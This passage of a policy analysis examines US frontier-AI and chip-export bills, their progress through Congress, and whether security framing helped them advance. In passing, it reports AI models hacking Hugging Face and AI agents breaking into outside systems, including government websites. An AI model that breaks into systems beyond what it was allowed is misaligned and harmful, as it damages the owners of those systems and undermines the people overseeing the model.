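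Critics also say that a ban pushes China to build its own chips, because Chinese chipmakers with no American competition get a captive market and the revenue to improve. Huang has made this case for years, and in May 2025 he called the export controls a failure. But Beijing seems to want its own chip industry whether or not American chips are available. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington allowed its sale again, so selling more chips might not have slowed Chinese chipmakers much.

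The MATCH Act is the sponsors' answer to this problem, and it makes the bills depend on one another. If the Netherlands and Japan cooperate, Chinese factories will struggle to replace the missing Nvidia chips. If they don't, or if the Commerce Department grants most requests to service the machines, the chip ban could help China's chip industry by removing its competition.

There is a similar trade-off over rented chips. A Chinese developer who trains a model in a Malaysian data center full of American chips can lose access overnight, and the operator can see at least how much computing it uses. The US can neither cut off nor monitor that developer in this way if it trains on Chinese chips at home. Someone who mainly wanted to know when a dangerous model was in training might therefore prefer to let the rentals continue under strict reporting, while someone who mainly wanted China to have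 less computing power would ban them. At the hearing, Scott took the second view, calling it unacceptable that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their models.

These bills restrict exports but not what developers in the United States may train or release, and this is the criticism supporters have the most trouble answering. The models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, and no chip bill would have restricted them. Warren acknowledges the difference between controlling exports and regulating American developers more openly than most of her colleagues. She told the hearing that the country needed to "rein in unlimited development" of AI and that she would fight for this in the next Congress. She then set that fight aside, because people who disagree about regulating AI at home can still agree on keeping it from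 the Chinese military.

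## Did the security framing decide which bills moved?

The security framing probably did not decide by itself which bills moved. Since 2025, sponsors have made a security case for every frontier AI bill that got past a committee, but they made the same kind of case for bills that did not advance. A bill's progress was more closely related to whether it would restrict what American companies build and release at home, and whether the White House objected to it.

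### The bills side by side

The table gives the status of the main bills as of December 7, 2026. One of them, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, restricts American investment in sensitive technologies, including AI, that have links to China and other countries of concern. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, thinks it may be the FY2026 defense act's most significant step toward separating the US and Chinese technology sectors.

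| Bill | Main aim | Whom it binds | Mandatory or voluntary for companies | Furthest stage | Defense act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Keep models from helping with weapons and cyberattacks | Developers, chip and cloud sellers | Mandatory | Referred to committee; lapsed | None |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Test models before release | Developers | Mandatory | Referred to committee | None |
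| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Developers | Mandatory | Referred to committees | None |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | Put CAISI into law | Commerce Department | Voluntary | House committee, 29–0 | None |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9333 | Share reports of AI flaws | NIST | Voluntary | House committee, 29–0 | None |
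| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, H.R. 3919 | Guard AI against theft | NSA | Voluntary | Enacted in a shorter form | FY2026 |
| AGI steering committee bill, S. 2604 | Prepare the Pentagon for AGI | Defense Department | No duties | Enacted in a changed form | FY2026 |
| COINS Act | Limit investment in Chinese technology | American investors | Mandatory | Enacted | FY2026 |
| GAIN AI Act | Put American chip buyers first | Chipmakers | Mandatory | Passed the Senate in its defense bill | Dropped from FY2026 |
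| AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875 / S. 4456 | Ban or review chip sales to China | Chip exporters | Mandatory | House committee, 42–2; in the agreed package | FY2027, pending |
| Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447 / S. 1705 | Detect chip smuggling | Chip exporters | Mandatory | House committee, 42–0; in the agreed package | FY2027, pending |
| MATCH Act, H.R. 8170 / S. 4281 | Keep chipmaking machines from China | Foreign toolmakers | Mandatory | House committee, 36–8; in the agreed package | FY2027, pending |
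| Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683 / S. 3519 | Stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad | Cloud providers, if Commerce acts | Up to Commerce | Passed the House, 369–22 | Similar language in FY2027, pending |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward informants | Federal government | Voluntary | Passed the Senate | None |

Three of these bills would regulate how American developers build and release models, and none has had a committee vote. Five restrict companies' dealings with China. Of those, the COINS Act is law, three are in the agreed package and the GAIN AI Act failed. The other six give tasks or powers to government agencies, and each has won at least one vote or gone into a defense act.

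The three bills on developers also use security language differently. Romney's bill was limited to weapons and cyberattacks, Hawley and Blumenthal's mixed national security with jobs and civil liberties, and the FRONTIER Act relies mostly on catastrophic risk. Romney's bill should have done best if wording were decisive. Its failure is only weak evidence against that because it had just fifteen days, but the other two have had months and are no further along.

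### Testing by agreement or by compulsion

S. 2938 would make government testing of frontier models mandatory, while H.R. 9363 would make it voluntary for developers. Only H.R. 9363 has had a markup. The testing mandate probably held S. 2938 back, but the committee chairs may also have mattered. The chairman of the committee that approved H.R. 9363 was a cosponsor, while S. 2938 is before a committee chaired by Ted Cruz, who has been negotiating his own bill.

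Comparing H.R. 9363 with Obernolte's 2024 bill for much the same center better shows the effect of wording alone. The House Science Committee approved both, although only the 2024 bill had "safety" in its purpose clause, and neither is known to have reached a House floor vote. The new wording might help in the Senate, where Cruz was among the opponents in 2024, but H.R. 9363 has not reached that chamber.

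In the defense act, Senator Rounds's Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee became the AI Futures Steering Committee. According to Kraus, an earlier version of the act defined AGI as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence in most cognitive tasks, and the final text dropped the definition. Negotiators evidently cared about the wording, but they kept the duty to prepare for AGI.

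### The GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks led both bills in the Senate and Warren backed them. Both entered the Senate's defense bill as measures against China, and the security argument hardly changed between 2025 and 2026.

Support in the House changed. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) noted that the House's defense bill had never included the GAIN AI Act. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act almost six months before the Senate's defense bill included it.

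The White House's position also changed. By the end of 2025 it was moving away from the Republican Party's China hawks on chip exports (The Hill, 2025), and it opposed the GAIN AI Act. In July 2026 the administration had still not taken a public position on the three chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by Sen. Jim Banks's office. Banks had also made the AI OVERWATCH Act easy for the president to accept. A release from his office the day before that item described the act as a way "to reinforce President Trump's policy" (Sen. Jim Banks's office, 2026). Senators had also cut its ban from two years to 18 months.

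Part of the GAIN AI Act may survive in the AI OVERWATCH Act. American Compass, a conservative think tank that lobbied for the chip bills with Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, says the bill requires that sales of other advanced chips not harm American supply. This condition is a looser version of the GAIN AI Act idea that negotiators rejected in 2025. The final text has not come out, so the condition could still be dropped.

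The COINS Act was in the same defense bill as the GAIN AI Act, relied on the same argument about China and also bound private companies, but it became law. Biden had ordered limits on US investment in some Chinese technology companies in 2023, and the Treasury Department's rules, some of which depend on how much computation was used to train an AI system, were still in force under Trump. Congress gave the department a firm legal basis for something it was already doing. Kraus calculates that the $150 million a year that the act authorizes for two years is about nine times what the department requested in early 2024. By comparison, H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI.

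Congress has been willing to bind companies on security grounds, mostly where the executive branch already had a similar policy. The Chip Security Act is a partial exception, since Trump's action plan only recommended exploring location checks, and the MATCH Act goes beyond what allies have agreed to. The next test may be Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act. If Hashim and colleagues are right that it would formalize the administration's current approach to approving models, Republicans should find it easier to support than S. 2938. But Trump may dislike turning a practice he can now change at will into a legal duty.

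In a coalition letter of June 17, 2026, FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions*, more than 20 experts and advocates asked the leaders of both parties to put five bills into the defense act. They made the same argument for all five, that the American lead over China was "real but fragile", but only three of the bills are now in the package, along with language on remote access to chips, the subject of a fourth. The fifth, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would punish distillation, does not appear in reports of the package.

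### Catastrophic risk without the security language

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is based on catastrophic risk, including loss of control, and it has stalled. That appears to support the view that safety language stops a bill from advancing, though its sponsors also used some security language. When they released the June draft, Trahan said AI threatened "our national security, our safety, and our workforce", according to Roll Call.

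Other evidence suggests that Republicans could accept those terms. Three of the bill's six sponsors were Republicans. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee with primary jurisdiction over the bill, said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The risk he described is loss of control, which involves no adversary. Still, there is no sign that he scheduled a markup.

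Trahan's revised bill has lost its main Republican supporter, Obernolte. Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking, but that he is not formally on the new bill. Both versions are about catastrophic risk, and either of two changes explains his absence better than the bill's language does. The new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, which was much of what Republicans and industry got from the July bargain, and Trahan had less need to compromise after Democrats won the House.

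The SAFE AI Act has a Republican cosponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, although it is more openly about AI safety than any competing bill. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities may grow. One Republican cosponsor on a discussion draft is not much, but the bill evidently did not need a security framing to get her support.

### Lobbying, committees and incidents

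Industry lobbying explains some of the results. In 2025 the companies were divided over the GAIN AI Act, and it failed. In July 2026, the item on Banks's site described significant opposition across the tech industry to all three chip bills, but Senate leaders still included them in their package of changes. Obernolte's 2024 bill failed despite industry support. Lobbying seems to work best when it reaches the president, as Nvidia's did in December 2025.

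Committee jurisdiction matters more, and a security case can affect a bill directly through it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three chip bills in the agreed package, and the House Intelligence Committee took up the AI security readiness bill. The commerce committees, which would have to approve rules for developers, have not marked up any of the three bills that contain such rules. A sponsor can steer a bill to a friendlier committee only by changing what the bill does. LaHood's readiness bill went to the Intelligence Committee because it assigned work to the NSA. Romney's bill was entirely about national security, but it regulated companies through the Commerce Department, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee.

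Security measures also have the advantage that they can be added to the annual defense bill. Kraus found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has taken place in that bill. ETO, a data project at Georgetown's CSET, counted 37 AI-related sections in the FY2026 act. That count is a poor guide to frontier rules, because many of the sections concern the military's own use of AI, such as a pilot program for maintaining ground vehicles. Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024) noted that a place in the Senate manager's package showed some support but did not ensure passage. The GAIN AI Act got further than that and still failed.

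Public incidents have helped some bills. The Super Micro indictment came a week before the vote on the Chip Security Act, and the Nvidia scandal made the chip package much harder to oppose. Incidents at American AI companies have had less effect on Congress. In September 2026, companies disclosed new cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems, including government websites. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On September 29, leading AI executives instead signed a voluntary accord with Trump on frontier safety.

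The contrast between the chip scandals and the agent incidents is the best evidence that the security framing affected which bills moved, because only the chip scandals involved a foreign adversary. But the chip bills were also further along, had the support of Republican chairmen and imposed no requirements on American developers, so it is impossible to say how much the foreign adversary mattered.

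### Research on framing

No published study appears to have measured how a security framing affects an AI bill's votes, cosponsors or public support.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint survey experiment in seven countries, in which researchers randomly varied several features of a proposal to see which ones changed people's support. The proposals covered AI in the workplace, in policing and in the military. In all three fields, respondents on average preferred safety to innovation, government to private authority, and international to national rules.

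The experiment varied where AI is used, not the arguments for a given rule, so it offers only a hint about the effect of security framing. If people prefer safety in the workplace as well as in the military, a sponsor may not need a military setting to win them over. Respondents also preferred international rules more strongly for military AI than for other uses, which seems to conflict with the idea that a security argument naturally leads voters to want their country to race others. These are averages across seven countries, though, and American opinion could differ.

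Respondents in the experiment also rated how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, as were people who knew more about AI. Trust in technology companies made no significant difference.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which survey answers depend on which others, to study attitudes to AI and EU regulation. Support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought existing policy was adequate, and much less directly on ideology. If Americans are similar, a voter who thinks current rules are too weak may support a bill whether or not it is framed as a security measure. However, people who focused on AI's risks held more ideological and emotional views than those who focused on its opportunities, so wording might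 matter more to them. The data are observational, so they can't show whether it does.

The Ronald Reagan Institute survey that Banks cited isn't evidence of a framing effect. A question that mentioned China's military drew seven points more support than one about strict chip limits, but the two questions also differed in what they proposed.

Researchers could test the framing's effect on public support fairly cheaply by showing people one bill summary and randomly varying a single sentence about its purpose, either protection from unsafe AI or protection from foreign adversaries. They would need about 1,600 people for each wording to detect a rise in support from 50 to 55 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Testing its effect on members of Congress is much harder, because the table has 14 bills and there are at least five explanations for their fates,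 several of which tend to occur together.

### The case for arguing in security terms

Defenders of the security framing can point to CAISI, which survived an administration that disliked the word "safety" and kept its testing work and some of its expertise because it had a national-security task. Advocates for AI safety also got provisions into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it directly advocated for the FY2026 act's security requirements for AI suppliers, helped the section on assessing models survive the final negotiations, and shaped both chambers' versions of the AGI committee. Interest groups have reasons to overstate their influence, but this one names the provisions it worked on.

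Starting small in a defense bill has older precedents. Basumallik and colleagues cite the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their nuclear weapons. It began as an amendment to a defense act, and later acts expanded it. More recently, the FY2019 defense act effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

Critics answer that CAISI survived in a weaker form, since it stopped publishing some of its findings in 2026. Basumallik and colleagues also warn that bodies like the AGI committee sometimes serve more to send a signal from Congress than to bring about serious action. Defenders can reply that it is easier to strengthen a weak center than to rebuild an abolished one, which seems right as long as someone in Congress keeps trying to strengthen it.

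The other main argument is that security framing wins support from both parties. The three House Foreign Affairs votes on chip bills, with at most eight members opposed, are strong evidence that concern about China unites members. They are weaker evidence that security framing does so for AI rules in general, since the House Science Committee was just as united on bills with no security argument. Security also didn't prevent a partisan fight over the defense act itself, which the House passed on a largely party-line vote (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

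The political case for the framing may also weaken in the new Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers mattered a lot to them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Sponsors will have less need for an argument that appeals to Republicans, except when they need 60 votes in the Senate or the president's signature.

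### The case against

The most common objection is that a security framing leaves out the danger that an AI system will escape human control. Romney's bill did leave it out, but Manchin and Murkowski's energy bill and Banks and Schiff's antitrust bill both covered it. Bills with a security framing can therefore address loss of control, though mostly by studying it or letting companies cooperate on it. Critics can fairly say that this means little because nobody is required to fix the danger.

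Critics of the security framing have a better case on harms at home. Job losses, discrimination and harm to children don't involve a foreign adversary, and in June Foushee withdrew her proposal to have the new center assess child safety. S. 2938, which covers labor markets and civil liberties, has not moved. Defenders answer that other committees can handle those subjects in separate bills, and that covering everything in one bill gives every opponent a reason to vote no. This is reasonable in principle, but Congress has had trouble passing the separate bills too.

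Another complaint is secrecy. The NSA's benchmark for frontier models is classified, and the White House has put its Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether such bodies are lenient with a favored company or harsh with a disfavored one. Defenders' reasons for keeping weapons tests secret apply to the test questions, but not to the rules for deciding which models to test or what happens to one that fails. Congress can require the rules to be published while the questions stay secret, much as it ordered the steering committee to publish the unclassified part of its report.

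The last objection is that talk of adversaries encourages a race. When Banks announced his chip bill, he said the winner of the AI race would decide "the future of global military superiority". The Pentagon already treats delay as a military risk. According to Kraus, its AI strategy directs officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" to target whatever slows AI down.

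Defenders of the security framing can reply that the race argument came first, since Vance was already dismissing "hand-wringing" about safety in February 2025, before members had introduced most of these bills. They can also point to Warren, who wants both tight export controls and limits on American developers. Few Republican sponsors of the chip bills have called for both, and unless more do, the critics are probably right that the security argument makes it easier to restrict sales to China than to slow down American developers.
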